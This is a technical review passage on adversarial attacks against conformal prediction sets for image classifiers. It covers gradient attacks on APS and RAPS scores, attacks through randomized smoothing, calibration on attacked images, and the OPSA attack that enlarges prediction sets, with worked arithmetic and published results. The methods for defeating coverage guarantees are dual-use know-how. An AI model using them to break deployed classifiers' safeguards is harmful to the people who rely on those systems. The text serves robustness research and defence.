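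A strong enough attack on the cross-entropy can still exclude the true label. Each label ranked below the true one has a probability of at most p. Once the image is misclassified, there are at most K − 2 such labels, so their total probability B plus p is at most (K − 1)·p. The true label is therefore excluded for any u when p is below (1 − q̂)/(K − 1). At q̂ = 0.95, this threshold is 0.0056 for ten labels and 0.00005 for a thousand. Undefended networks often give the true labels of attacked images probabilities that low, which would explain why ordinary PGD also broke APS sets in the experiments of Gendler and colleagues. The choice of objective should matter most when the budget is small, the network is hardened or there are many labels.

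### Following a score that depends on ranks

Running PGD on the APS score itself fails on images where the true label is ranked first, which are the ones an attacker most wants to break. As long as the true label stays first, its score is only u·p, so gradient ascent makes the network more confident in the right answer. At q̂ = 0.95, the attack can then exclude the true label only when u exceeds 0.95, which happens 5% of the time.

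The large increase in the score occurs only when a rival label overtakes the one being scored. If dog overtakes fox when both are at 0.475 and u is 0.5, fox's score jumps from 0.24 to 0.71. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump because it treats the set of higher-ranked labels as fixed.

Soft ranking replaces the yes-or-no comparison with a sigmoid σ, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

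s_soft(x, y) = Σ p(y′ | x) · σ( (p(y′ | x) − p(y | x)) / T ) over all y′ ≠ y, plus u · p(y | x)

The soft score approaches the real score as the temperature T shrinks. A rival label now adds to the score as it approaches the true label, as well as after passing it, but this effect is weak when the rival is far behind. On the clean fox image (0.80 for fox, 0.15 for dog), with u = 0.5 and T = 0.1, the soft score still rises when fox gains probability at dog's expense. In version B (0.50 for fox, 0.45 for dog), it rises when dog gains at fox's expense, so the gradient leads towards the jump. An attacker can avoid the problem on clean images by maximising cross-entropy until some label overtakes the true one, then switching to the soft score.

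Yan and colleagues use similar techniques to train networks. They replace set membership with a sigmoid of the distance between the threshold and the score, and use smooth sorting to make the threshold differentiable. An attacker can skip the smooth sorting under clean calibration, because the threshold q̂ is a fixed number. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses sigmoids in the same way for an attack on set size.

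A search that uses only the model's outputs can evaluate the true APS score, including its jumps, and is the natural choice when the attacker makes discrete edits, such as changes to a graph. But if the search accepts only changes that raise the score, it will still reject the first reductions in a confident true label's probability, so it too has to begin with another objective.

### What the rank penalty in RAPS changes

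Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), which Angelopoulos, Bates, Malik and Jordan proposed in 2020, add a penalty for low-ranked labels to keep sets small:

s_RAPS(x, y) = s_APS(x, y) + λ · max(0, rank(y) − k)

Here rank(y) is the position of label y when the labels are sorted by probability, and the user chooses the penalty λ and the number k of ranks exempt from it.

The rank penalty in RAPS gives the attacker a second way to exclude the true label. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities to 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 (true), 0.16 and 0.10, and both scores use a threshold of 0.95, although in practice each has its own q̂. With u = 0.5, the true label's APS score is 0.655, so it stays in the set. With λ = 0.1 and k = 1, RAPS adds 0.3 because the label ranks fourth, and the resulting score of 0.955 excludes it. An attacker can therefore succeed against RAPS by moving several labels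 slightly ahead of the true one, without concentrating as much probability on them as APS would require.

The penalty also caps the set's size, because no label ranked lower than k + q̂/λ can enter. In this example, the cap is ten labels. This restrains size attacks, but a coverage attack that pushes the true label to eleventh place succeeds regardless of the probabilities. As λ grows, a coverage attack only has to push the true label out of the top few, and methods for doing this to ordinary classifiers already exist. The rank is a step function, so gradient attacks need a soft version of it here too.

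Liu and colleagues tested APS and RAPS against ordinary PGD, with 100 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This attack does not account for either score's ranking.

### Attacking through the noise

A smoothed score averages over noisy copies of the image, so an attack on the base network can be weak against it. On a CIFAR image, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, some 110 times the attack budget of 0.125. The copies therefore lie far from the image where the attacker computed the gradient. A perturbation can fool the network on that image but hardly change the average, in which case measured coverage overstates robustness.

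The remedy is to attack the average. At each step the attacker

1. draws N noise vectors v₁, …, v_N and adds each to the current image x̃;
2. computes the gradient of the score at each noisy copy and averages the results, g = (1/N) Σ ∇ s(x̃ + vᵢ, y);
3. moves x̃ along g and projects it back into the budget.

Yan and colleagues use the same approximation with respect to the network's weights when they train through the smoothing, with eight noise samples per image. SmoothAdv, the version of PGD that Salman and colleagues designed for smoothed classifiers in 2019, uses it with respect to the image.

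For LAC, the smoothed score rises exactly when the average probability of the true label falls, so maximising −log of that average attacks the score directly. Maximising the average cross-entropy of the noisy copies does not, because it can change while the score stays the same. Two copies with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same smoothed LAC score as two copies at 0.5, but their average cross-entropy is 1.20 instead of 0.69. An attacker who averages losses would put effort into making a few copies extremely wrong.

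For APS, averaging gradients leaves out the jumps. A one-dimensional example shows why. Let a score be 0 to the left of a boundary and 1 to the right. Its average over Gaussian noise is a smooth curve with a clear slope at the boundary, yet the gradient at every single copy is zero, and so is the average of those gradients. Soft ranking inside each copy avoids this. So does the identity

∇ E[ s(x + v, y) ] = E[ s(x + v, y) · v ] / σ²

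which needs only score values and holds for discontinuous scores too. The price is a very noisy estimate when the input has thousands of pixels.

Some defences count how many noisy copies of an input pass a score cutoff instead of averaging the copies' scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) calibrates both the cutoff and the share of copies that must pass it for a label to enter the set. An attacker gains most by targeting copies that barely pass the cutoff, and gains nothing by worsening the score of a copy that already fails.

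### What the published tests measured

An attack poorly matched to a defence can make an ordinary classifier look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences and found that seven appeared robust because their gradients misled attackers. After correcting the gradients, which for randomised defences meant averaging over the randomness, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry (2020) then broke thirteen more defences whose designers had already attempted adaptive tests, and concluded that evaluators must design a new attack for each defence. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite the 2018 paper as a reason to prefer provable guarantees for conformal sets.

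A guarantee also has to cover the attacker's method. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a relaxed form of robustness from Ghosh and colleagues that assumes perturbations come from a specified distribution and covers only a proportion of them. It does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

Most tests of smoothed conformal sets have used attacks adapted to the smoothing but not to the score. Gendler and colleagues used PGD against ordinary sets and SmoothAdv against smoothed ones, for both LAC and APS, and Yan and colleagues also used SmoothAdv for smoothed scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues in 2024 describe their attack only as PGD. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.125 and σ = 0.25, their robust sets kept coverage above the target under this attack. Their proof doesn't depend on this test, but if the PGD attack ignored the noise, the test would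 exaggerate the margin above the target. In 2025, they used PGD only for ordinary sets and PGDSmooth for smoothed ones, noting that PGDSmooth is the stronger attack against smoothed sets.

That remark is the nearest thing to a direct comparison. Gendler and colleagues never ran both of their attacks on the same predictor. The algebra shows that an APS or RAPS predictor's coverage can differ between a generic attack and an attack on its own score, but the literature on robust conformal sets appears to contain no measurement of both for the same predictor.

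Comparisons across scores can also mislead if they report coverage under attack without set size. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes an attack on language models that sharply reduced LAC coverage on a targeted group of questions but changed APS coverage on the corresponding group by between −3 and +6 percentage points. The APS sets contained on average 4.0 of the 4 answer options, so they excluded almost none, and their coverage is little evidence that APS is robust.

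Yan and colleagues report both in their tests. They attacked the smoothed sets built with the enlarged threshold, using the budgets from the 2022 experiments and a coverage target of 90%. They also tried a transformed score, which replaces each base score with its rank among the scores of 500 held-out images and passes that rank through a steep sigmoid centred at 0.9.

| Benchmark and score | Coverage, original | Set size, original | Coverage, transformed | Set size, transformed |
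|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LAC | 93.5% | 2.11 | 90.9% | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, APS | 95.7% | 2.75 | 92.1% | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-100, LAC | 93.4% | 14.3 | 90.9% | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, APS | 93.5% | 16.2 | 91.3% | 12.8 |
| ImageNet, LAC | 94.1% | 16.6 | 90.5% | 8.5 |
| ImageNet, APS | 95.4% | 51.7 | 91.2% | 30.2 |

The transformation preserves the order of the scores, so without smoothing it would leave every prediction set unchanged. With smoothing, it changes what the attacker should aim for. The sigmoid is so steep that the transformed score is close to 0 or 1 on almost every noisy copy, so its average is practically the share of copies whose base score exceeds the 90% quantile. Suppose that quantile corresponds to a true-label probability of 0.30. An attack that leaves four copies with true-label probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50 pushes two scores above the quantile. An attack that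 leaves them at 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 pushes three above it, but an attack on the average probability would choose the first because its average is lower. An attack that targets the share of copies above the quantile might therefore bring the coverage in the table closer to 90%, though not below it if the smoothing were exact.

### The gap that finite sampling left

In practice, the defender averages over a finite number of noisy copies of the input, which introduces an estimation error. Yan and colleagues pointed out that the original guarantee is invalid because it ignores this error.

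For one score the error is easy to bound. Hoeffding's inequality says that, except with probability β, an average of N values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by at most

b = √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

and the same holds for an error in the other direction. With β = 0.001, b is 0.116 for 256 copies and 0.232 for 64. The difficulty, they argue, lies in the threshold, which depends on every calibration score. If each of 10,000 scores is within its bound with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is about 0.0045%.

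Their corrected method, RSCP+, avoids bounding the calibration errors by treating the sampled average Ŝ itself as the nonconformity score. Independent noise keeps these scores exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee holds for clean inputs. Only the step from the clean test image x to the attacked one x̃ needs a bound. It goes from the sampled clean score to the exact one, from there to the exact attacked score by the smoothing argument, and back to a sampled score. With probability at least 1 − 2β,

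Ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹( Ŝ(x, y) + b ) + δ/σ )

The defender replaces Ŝ(x, y) with the calibrated threshold, adds to the prediction set every label that satisfies the inequality, and calibrates to 1 − α + 2β to account for the two chances of error.

The allowance b can greatly enlarge prediction sets because it is added twice. In the earlier example with δ/σ = 0.5, the threshold of 0.40 on the transformed scale corresponds to an average score of 0.655. Exact smoothing would raise the cutoff to 0.816. With 256 copies, b is 0.116. Adding it once gives 0.772, the allowance for the attack raises this to 0.893, and adding b again gives 1.009. No score exceeds 1, so the set includes every label. With 4,096 copies, the cutoff is 0.866 and the set can include at most seven labels.

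Yan and colleagues saw this in practice. Without the transformed score, RSCP+ returned every label on CIFAR-10 (10 labels), CIFAR-100 (100) and ImageNet (1,000). With it, LAC sets averaged 2.29 labels on CIFAR-10 and 26.1 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they averaged 59.1 with a bound that uses the variance among the noisy copies. That average had a standard deviation of 136 across random splits, because some splits still produced full sets. Using 1,024 copies instead of 256 reduced the average to 10.3. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* objects that the transformation is not guaranteed to shrink the sets and depends on how well the held-out images represent the calibration data. Yan and colleagues also constructed an artificial case in which it makes the sets slightly larger.

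Bounding all calibration scores at once is more feasible than the figure of 0.0045% suggests, because the allowance grows only with the square root of a logarithm. With 256 copies and a total failure probability of 0.1%, it rises from 0.116 for one score to 0.177 for 10,000 scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues bounded all the scores this way in 2024, using 10,000 copies per image and much smaller calibration sets. The original smoothing bound still gave sets containing nearly all ten CIFAR-10 labels at large budgets. Their own bound, which uses the whole distribution of the noisy scores instead of only its mean, kept the sets small.

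No published attack appears to have exploited the sampling gap. The original method's coverage in the table, between 93.4% and 95.7%, was measured without any correction, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected version works well empirically. Fresh noise for each query leaves an attacker little to exploit, because the standard error of an average of 256 values between 0 and 1 is at most about 0.03, the attacker cannot choose the error's sign, and the calibration scores contain errors of the same kind. A defender who reused the same noise for every query would lose this protection, because the smoothing bound does not apply to an average over a fixed, known set of points.

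## When the calibration images are attacked too: full coverage, useless sets

In 2024 Liu and colleagues attacked conformal sets with a larger budget than the 2022 experiments used. The sets kept their coverage but grew until they contained nearly every label.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks without adversarial training, and a coverage target of 90%. The attacker ran PGD against APS and RAPS for 100 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Both methods kept good coverage, but their average set sizes came close to the number of classes, 10 and 100. On clean images, sets from the same networks averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100.

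The smoothed method of Gendler and colleagues also kept its coverage but produced sets too large to be useful when attacked with 20 steps of PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the method fails under strong attacks. The budget may be only part of the reason, because smoothing needs a network trained on noisy images, and they describe these networks as trained in the standard way.

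### Why coverage held

These results differ from the earlier ones, in which a weaker attack cut coverage to about 30%, because of the calibration data. Liu and colleagues state that the same adversary attacked both the calibration and the test images. If the defender treats both groups alike, their scores are exchangeable again, and the coverage theorem applies to attacked images as it does to clean ones, however strong the attack.

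(They also write that Gendler and colleagues used the same setting. That cannot be right for the collapse to 30%, since attacking both groups alike would have kept coverage near 90%. The 2022 threshold came from clean images.)

The nine calibration images in the fox example have clean scores from 0.02 to 0.70, and with α = 0.2 the threshold is the eighth smallest, 0.45. Suppose an attack adds 0.44 to every true label's score, capped at 1. The attacked scores are then 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.54, 0.59, 0.66, 0.74, 0.89 and 1.00, so the threshold rises to 0.89. The table compares the two thresholds on nine test images with the same scores, and on the fox image before and after an attack of about this strength.

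| | Clean calibration | Attacked calibration |
|---|---|---|
| q̂ | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Probability a label needs | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attacked test images covered | 0 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Set for the attacked fox (0.38 fox, 0.57 dog, 0.05 cat) | {dog} | {fox, dog} |
| Set for the clean fox (0.80 fox, 0.15 dog, 0.05 cat) | {fox} | {fox, dog} |

Calibrating on attacked images puts the correct label back in the attacked fox image's prediction set, but it also adds wrong labels to the clean fox image's set. The defender uses one threshold for all images, so users with clean images get larger sets too.

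A stronger attack raises the threshold further. If PGD leaves most true labels with a probability of 0.0001, q̂ rises to about 0.9999, and any label with a probability of at least 0.0001 enters the set. On an undefended network, the true label can end up near the bottom of the ranking, so a set that includes it must include almost all the other labels too. With clean calibration, the same failure appears as a loss of coverage.

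### What adversarial training recovers

Liu and colleagues infer that conformal prediction needs adversarial training to be useful under attack. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on attacked images and trained it further against PGD with a budget of 8/255. They used the two CIFAR benchmarks, Caltech-256 (photographs of objects in 257 classes) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 kinds of bird), with one fifth of each test set for calibration. The attacker again altered both the calibration and the test images. The figures below are averages over 15 trials with APS.

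| Benchmark | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Coverage, AutoAttack | Set size, AutoAttack | Set size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.75% | 93.25% | 2.54 | 3.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.89% | 91.99% | 14.29 | 23.79 |
| Caltech-256 | 43.41% | 94.35% | 23.73 | 43.20 |
| CUB-200 | 23.34% | 91.87% | 17.75 | 37.37 |

A set of two or three labels out of ten is a large improvement on a nearly full one, especially from a network whose top guess is wrong more than half the time. Fourteen labels out of a hundred may help a person narrow down a search, but few automatic systems could act on them. Adversarial training also makes the sets larger on clean images. They averaged 1.62 labels on CIFAR-10 and 6.19 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.03 and 2.39 for the ordinary networks.

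The last two columns show that AutoAttack gives smaller sets than PGD, half the size on CUB-200, even though it lowers accuracy by a further two to four percentage points. This is probably because AutoAttack stops working on an image once the top label changes. The true label can then still rank second with a fairly high probability, so q̂ doesn't have to rise far to include it. PGD uses all 100 steps to push the true label's probability down. A deployer who chose AutoAttack for the calibration step because of its reputation would therefore get a lower threshold, and less protection against an attacker who ran plain PGD.

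The AutoAttack coverage figures are also higher than the theorem allows. With 2,000 calibration images and no ties, exact split conformal prediction should cover at most 90.05% of CIFAR-10 images on average, but the table shows 93.25%. An implementation that never returns an empty set would explain the excess, because it would include the top label in cases where the model is very confident and APS would sometimes leave that label out. Sets tuned to exactly 90% coverage would be somewhat smaller than those in the table.

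The attack budget matters more than any of this. Liu and colleagues varied the PGD budget on Caltech-256 and found that the average set contained 22 labels at 4/255, 43 at 8/255, 79 at 12/255 and 137 at 16/255, which is more than half of the classes. Coverage stayed between 89.7% and 92.7% throughout, so coverage alone would not reveal how much more harm the larger budgets do.

Better accuracy under attack does not guarantee smaller sets. MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified images, raised accuracy under AutoAttack on all four benchmarks but also enlarged the sets on all four. Liu and colleagues criticise TRADES for the same reason, though their evidence is less clear. TRADES, another variant, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Under PGD, its sets were larger than those of plain adversarial training on every benchmark,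 but under AutoAttack they were smaller on three of the four.

Their own remedy changes how the network is trained. One version penalizes the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which discourages the network from spreading probability over many labels. Another gives extra weight to training images whose true label ranks near the top but not first, on the reasoning that images whose true label ranks very low are not worth the effort. The weighting reduced the average set size under AutoAttack from 14.29 to 11.61 labels on CIFAR-100 and from 23.73 to 18.54 on Caltech-256. Part of this reduction comes from coverage moving closer to 90%, though their plots also show smaller sets at equal coverage. CIFAR-10 left almost no room for improvement.

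All of these attacks target the top label. Liu and colleagues also tried one that maximises the entropy of the prediction, which should produce larger sets. On CIFAR-100 with plain adversarial training, the average set had 23.82 labels under this attack, almost the same as the 23.79 under ordinary PGD. Either the network was equally robust to both attacks or entropy is a poor proxy for set size.

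### Calibrating for an attack of a guessed strength

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their setting is its assumption that the defender knows the attack. Qian and Xing (first appeared November 2025, later at ICML 2026) study what happens when the defender knows the kind of attack but misjudges its strength.

In this threat model, the attacker has full access to the network and alters each test image within an ℓ∞ budget of ε_test. The defender runs the same attack on the calibration images with a budget of ε_cal, which may be larger or smaller than ε_test, and computes a LAC threshold from the attacked images. Clean calibration is the special case ε_cal = 0.

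With the nine images, suppose the defender expects a shift of 0.25. The attacked calibration scores then give q̂ = 0.70. If the attacker shifts the scores by 0.44 instead, the sets cover six of the nine test images, compared with eight if the defender had guessed correctly and none with clean calibration. A defender who prepared for 0.44 and faced no attack would cover all nine, but with larger sets than necessary.

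The main theorem of Qian and Xing describes this for small budgets. Let r be the rate at which the attack lowers the true label's probability per unit of budget, for images near the threshold, and let d be the density of true-label probabilities there. Leaving aside errors from training and from the finite calibration set,

coverage ≈ (1 − α) − r · d · (ε_test − ε_cal)

The attack lowers each image's probability by about r · ε_test, and calibration lowers the required probability by about r · ε_cal. Only the difference matters, and d says how many images that difference carries across the threshold. (The proof as first posted counts the difference twice, which doubles the predicted loss when the attacker is stronger than expected. The formula here leaves out the duplicate.)

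If the approximation holds, coverage rises steadily with ε_cal, so the defender can adjust coverage by changing the strength of the calibration attack. A defender who accepts coverage within β of the target can tolerate attacks from ε_cal − β/(r·d) to ε_cal + β/(r·d). With the duplicate, the range in the original proof is half as wide, which errs on the side of caution.

A budget of 8/255 may be too large for this approximation, so only measurements can show how useful it is.

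### Measured coverage when the strengths differ

Qian and Xing trained a ResNet-50d and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and TinyImageNet. They calibrated on images attacked with single-step FGSM at a strength of 8/255 or 16/255. The test images were attacked with the same method, at strengths from 6/255 below the calibration strength to 6/255 above it. The target coverage was 90%, with a tolerance of two percentage points.

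For networks without adversarial training, the formula fits well. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, calibrated at 8/255, coverage fell from 93.0% against a test attack of 2/255 to 85.2% against one of 14/255, or about 0.65 points per 1/255. At that rate, a tolerance of two points should allow an error of 3/255 in either direction, and coverage did stay between 88% and 92% for all attacks from 4/255 to 10/255. Coverage for the ResNet-50d on CIFAR-100 fell twice as fast, from 96.8% to 81.2%, and stayed within the two-point tolerance only from 7/255 to 9/255. The defender cannot know how wide this range is for a particular network without running this kind of test on it.

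Qian and Xing report that the range widens as ε_cal increases. The gain is small. For the vision transformer trained at 4/255, the range grew from six of the tested budgets to seven on CIFAR-10 and stayed at five on CIFAR-100.

Coverage declined only gently, to 85% against a much stronger attack than expected, partly because the sets excluded so few labels. Against that attack they held an average of 7.9 of the 10 labels, and eight labels drawn at random would cover 80% of images. Even against the weakest test attack, 2/255, the sets averaged 8.0 labels, because the threshold had already been loosened for an attack of 8/255.

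Calibrating against a stronger attack raises coverage but makes the prediction sets larger. Against a test attack of 12/255 on CIFAR-100, the transformer trained at 4/255 covered 86.8% of images when calibrated at 8/255 and 92.9% when calibrated at 16/255, while the average set grew from 17 labels to 31.

### When a weaker attack does more harm

Stronger adversarial training can make the results worse. The table shows the vision transformer's results on CIFAR-10 for different attack budgets during training, with the calibration images attacked at 8/255.

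| Training budget | Coverage, test attack 2/255 | Coverage, 8/255 | Coverage, 14/255 | Set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The network trained at 12/255 falls to 70.7% coverage when an attacker uses a quarter of the expected budget. A defender who tests only with the attack used for calibration would miss this, because in that test (the middle column) the network is the best of the five, with 90% coverage and barely more than one label per set. Raising the calibration strength from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers the same network's coverage against a 10/255 test attack from 91.2% to 88.8%.

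This contradicts the monotone relation that Qian and Xing present as their first finding and illustrate with networks trained at 4/255. The pattern resembles catastrophic overfitting, a known defect of training with single-step attacks. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a network that sees enough of these perturbations can learn to infer the label from them. Strongly attacked images then become easier to classify than weakly attacked ones, which makes the calibration scores, and therefore the threshold, too low. Networks with this defect usually do very badly against PGD, so that would be the obvious next test. The ResNet-50d showed no such reversal on CIFAR-10, where at every training budget coverage fell as the test attack grew.

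Whether adversarial training shrinks the sets also depends on the benchmark. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, with calibration and test attacks both at 8/255, training at 8/255 reduced the average set from 70 labels to 5. This reduction may reflect the same defect, as coverage was lower against the weakest attacks there too. For the ResNet-50d on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same training enlarged the sets from 166 labels to 187.

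### Can the defender guess the attack?

Calibrating on attacked images could in principle give a real coverage guarantee. Suppose the defender found, for each calibration image, the perturbation within the budget that raises the true label's score the most, and computed q̂ from those worst-case scores. A test image's worst-case score would be exchangeable with them, so it would be at most q̂ with probability at least 1 − α. An attacker limited to the same budget could not produce a higher score, so the true label would stay in the set with at least that probability. The defender would need to know the attacker's budget but not the attack algorithm.

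The worst perturbation is hard to find, and if PGD or FGSM misses it, q̂ is too low by an unknown amount. The defender needs an attack on the score the system actually uses, and it must be at least as strong as the attacker's. For APS, PGD on the cross-entropy loss is not necessarily strong enough (see the algebra in the previous section).

The transformers trained at 12/255 show how large the error can be. A perturbation of 2/255 is allowed under a budget of 8/255, so the defender should have considered it, but the calibration attack missed it because FGSM always uses the full budget. Searching over several strengths for each image and keeping the highest score would have raised the threshold in this case, but it would still have given no guarantee against PGD.

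Guessing the algorithm or the norm wrong may matter as much as guessing the strength wrong, but the mismatch experiments of Qian and Xing vary only the strength. The set sizes reported by Liu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm matters a good deal, since on CUB-200 calibration for PGD requires sets about twice as large as calibration for AutoAttack at the same budget. These sizes don't show how far coverage would fall if the defender calibrated for one algorithm and faced the other, and nobody seems to have measured that on these networks.

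Both papers attack every test image, while a deployed system would probably see a few attacked images among many ordinary ones. With a threshold calibrated on clean images, the undefended CIFAR-10 network of 2022 has 90% coverage on clean images and 27.3% on attacked ones. If 5% of inputs were attacked, overall coverage would fall only to 86.9%, but all of the loss would be on images that somebody had a reason to attack. Calibrating on attacked images would also enlarge the sets for the 95% of inputs that were not attacked.

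A deployer who has no defence should look first at the results with clean calibration, since that is how the system would run during an unexpected attack, and the drop in coverage is the expected harm. The results with attacked calibration show how large the sets become when the defender prepares for the attack. If the sets under attack hold nearly every label, as on the networks without adversarial training, no choice of threshold will fix this and the network itself has to change. If they hold two or three labels, preparing may be worthwhile, provided that coverage also survives attacks not used for calibration, including weaker ones.

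## An attack built to enlarge the set: OPSA

The attacks in the experiments above targeted the top label, and the large sets were a by-product. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, ICML 2025) introduces the Optimal Size Attack (OPSA), which is designed to enlarge the sets directly. In most of the paper's tests, OPSA produced larger sets than PGD did, but usually by only a few per cent.

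### What the attack maximises

Bao and colleagues put a label k into the set when its logit f_k(x) reaches a floor τ. A logit is the raw output that a network produces for a label before it converts all outputs to probabilities. Like a rank, the number of labels above the floor has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a sum of sigmoids, the soft set size:

M_T(x, τ) = Σ σ( (f_k(x) − τ) / T ) over all labels k

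A label far above the floor adds almost 1 to the sum, one far below adds almost 0, and one exactly at the floor adds one half. The temperature T sets how sharply the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1.

An attacker who knew the defender's floor could maximise this sum as it stands. OPSA does without the floor and uses the true label's own logit on the perturbed image:

maximise over δ: Σ σ( (f_k(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ)) / T )

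where y is the true label and δ is a perturbation within the budget. The algorithm then resembles PGD.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ from within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to δ. Since f_y appears in every term, the gradient favours changes that lower the true label's logit as well as changes that raise the others.
3. Move δ along the gradient. The published pseudocode takes a plain gradient step, but the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value to the recent size of its gradient.
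4. Project δ back into the budget, and clip it so that every pixel value of x + δ stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, ten times in the experiments.

As T falls towards zero, each sigmoid approaches 1 if label k outscores the true label and 0 if it scores lower. The true label's own term is always one half, so the objective approaches r + 1/2, where r is the number of labels that outscore the true one. The smallest thresholded set that contains the true label has r + 1 members, and OPSA is designed to make that set as large as possible.

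The attacker does not need to know α or q̂, because neither appears in this count. The count uses the true label as the reference for every comparison. An attacker without the true label could use the network's top label on the clean image instead, but would aim at the wrong target whenever that label was incorrect.

OPSA's objective suits calibration on attacked examples, where the defender has to loosen the threshold until the prediction sets include 90% of the true labels. The more wrong labels outscore the true ones, the more wrong labels the sets also include.

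### How OPSA differs from cross-entropy

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the same logit differences:

−log p(y | x) = log( 1 + Σ exp(f_k − f_y) ) over all k ≠ y

Cross-entropy weights the gap between label k and the true label y by p_k, the probability of label k, so the attack focuses mostly on the strongest rival. At T = 1, OPSA weights the same gap by p_k · p_y / (p_k + p_y)², where p_y is the probability of the true label. This weight is largest when the two labels are equally probable and shrinks when either is much more probable than the other.

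Suppose the true label has a probability of 0.02, one rival has 0.90 and eight other labels have 0.01 each. Cross-entropy weights the strong rival 90 times as heavily as each of the eight. OPSA weights each of the eight about ten times as heavily as the strong rival, because they are still less probable than the true label. The table compares this outcome with one that spreads the probability almost evenly.

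| | Concentrated | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Probabilities of the nine wrong labels | 0.90, then 0.01 each | 0.106 each |
| Labels above the true one | 1 | 9 |
| Cross-entropy | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| OPSA objective at T = 1 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

Maximising cross-entropy favours the concentrated outcome, while OPSA favours the spread one. Whether a small perturbation can reach the spread outcome depends on the network.

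The temperature experiments cast doubt on the idea that counting labels drives the attack. Bao and colleagues varied T against a CIFAR-100 network that they had hardened with OPSA. The average set had 22.1 labels at T = 0.001, 29.4 at T = 0.1, 33.3 at T = 1 and 33.5 from T = 10 upwards. The lowest temperature comes closest to an exact count but gave the weakest attack, presumably because the sigmoid is then flat almost everywhere and its gradient vanishes. At T = 1000 the sigmoid is nearly linear, so the attack just raises the average logit relative to the true label's logit instead of counting labels. It still produced slightly larger sets than T = 1, the setting used in the main experiments.

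### Measured set sizes

The main experiments used a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 and the coverage target was 90%. The CIFAR experiments used 2,000 images for calibration and 8,000 for testing. The attacker altered both the calibration and test images, which preserves coverage, so set size is the only measure of harm. Every network had some form of adversarial training.

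The training methods include FGSM, PGD, TRADES, MART and BETA. BETA is an earlier method in which the attacker and defender optimise different objectives. The table gives average set sizes.

| Benchmark and training | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD, 40 steps | OPSA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 2.00 | 5.77 | 7.07 | 7.29 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 4.15 | 4.16 | 4.47 | 4.50 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1.51 | 2.66 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
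| CIFAR-10, MART | 1.29 | 3.95 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| CIFAR-10, BETA | 7.06 | 7.71 | 6.84 | 7.34 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 8.81 | 13.70 | 32.04 | 32.30 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 8.65 | 13.58 | 35.14 | 35.38 |

PGD enlarged the prediction sets nearly as much as OPSA did. On the FGSM-trained CIFAR-100 network, the sets averaged 64.95 labels under PGD and 65.56 under OPSA. Across networks trained with FGSM, PGD, TRADES and MART on all three benchmarks, OPSA's sets were between 0.6% and 4.0% larger than those from the stronger of two PGD attacks, one with 10 steps and one with 40.

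These small gains are hard to interpret because coverage also differed between the attacks. On the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, the sets covered 88.3% of images under PGD and 89.6% under OPSA. Sets with all ten labels would cover 100%, so raising coverage from 88.3% to 100% would add an average of a quarter of a label per percentage point. The 1.3-point difference in coverage could therefore account for the whole 0.22-label gap in set size. Coverage was higher under OPSA in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the other two, MART on CIFAR-100 and TRADES on mini-ImageNet, OPSA gave larger sets at slightly lower coverage, so its objective probably does increase set size.

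AutoAttack was far weaker than PGD on most networks, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The BETA-trained CIFAR-10 network is the exception in the table, with sets of 7.71 labels under AutoAttack and 7.34 under OPSA. This network already returned 7.06 labels on clean images, and a single FGSM step reduced that to 3.20. This suggests that the network has learnt something about particular attacks, like the transformers of Qian and Xing that did worse against weak attacks than strong ones. On mini-ImageNet, BETA training failed altogether. The network's accuracy was 1.56%, which is chance level for the 64 classes in the benchmark's training part. Its sets averaged 57.5 labels, about 90% of the classes, as expected of a network that has learnt nothing.

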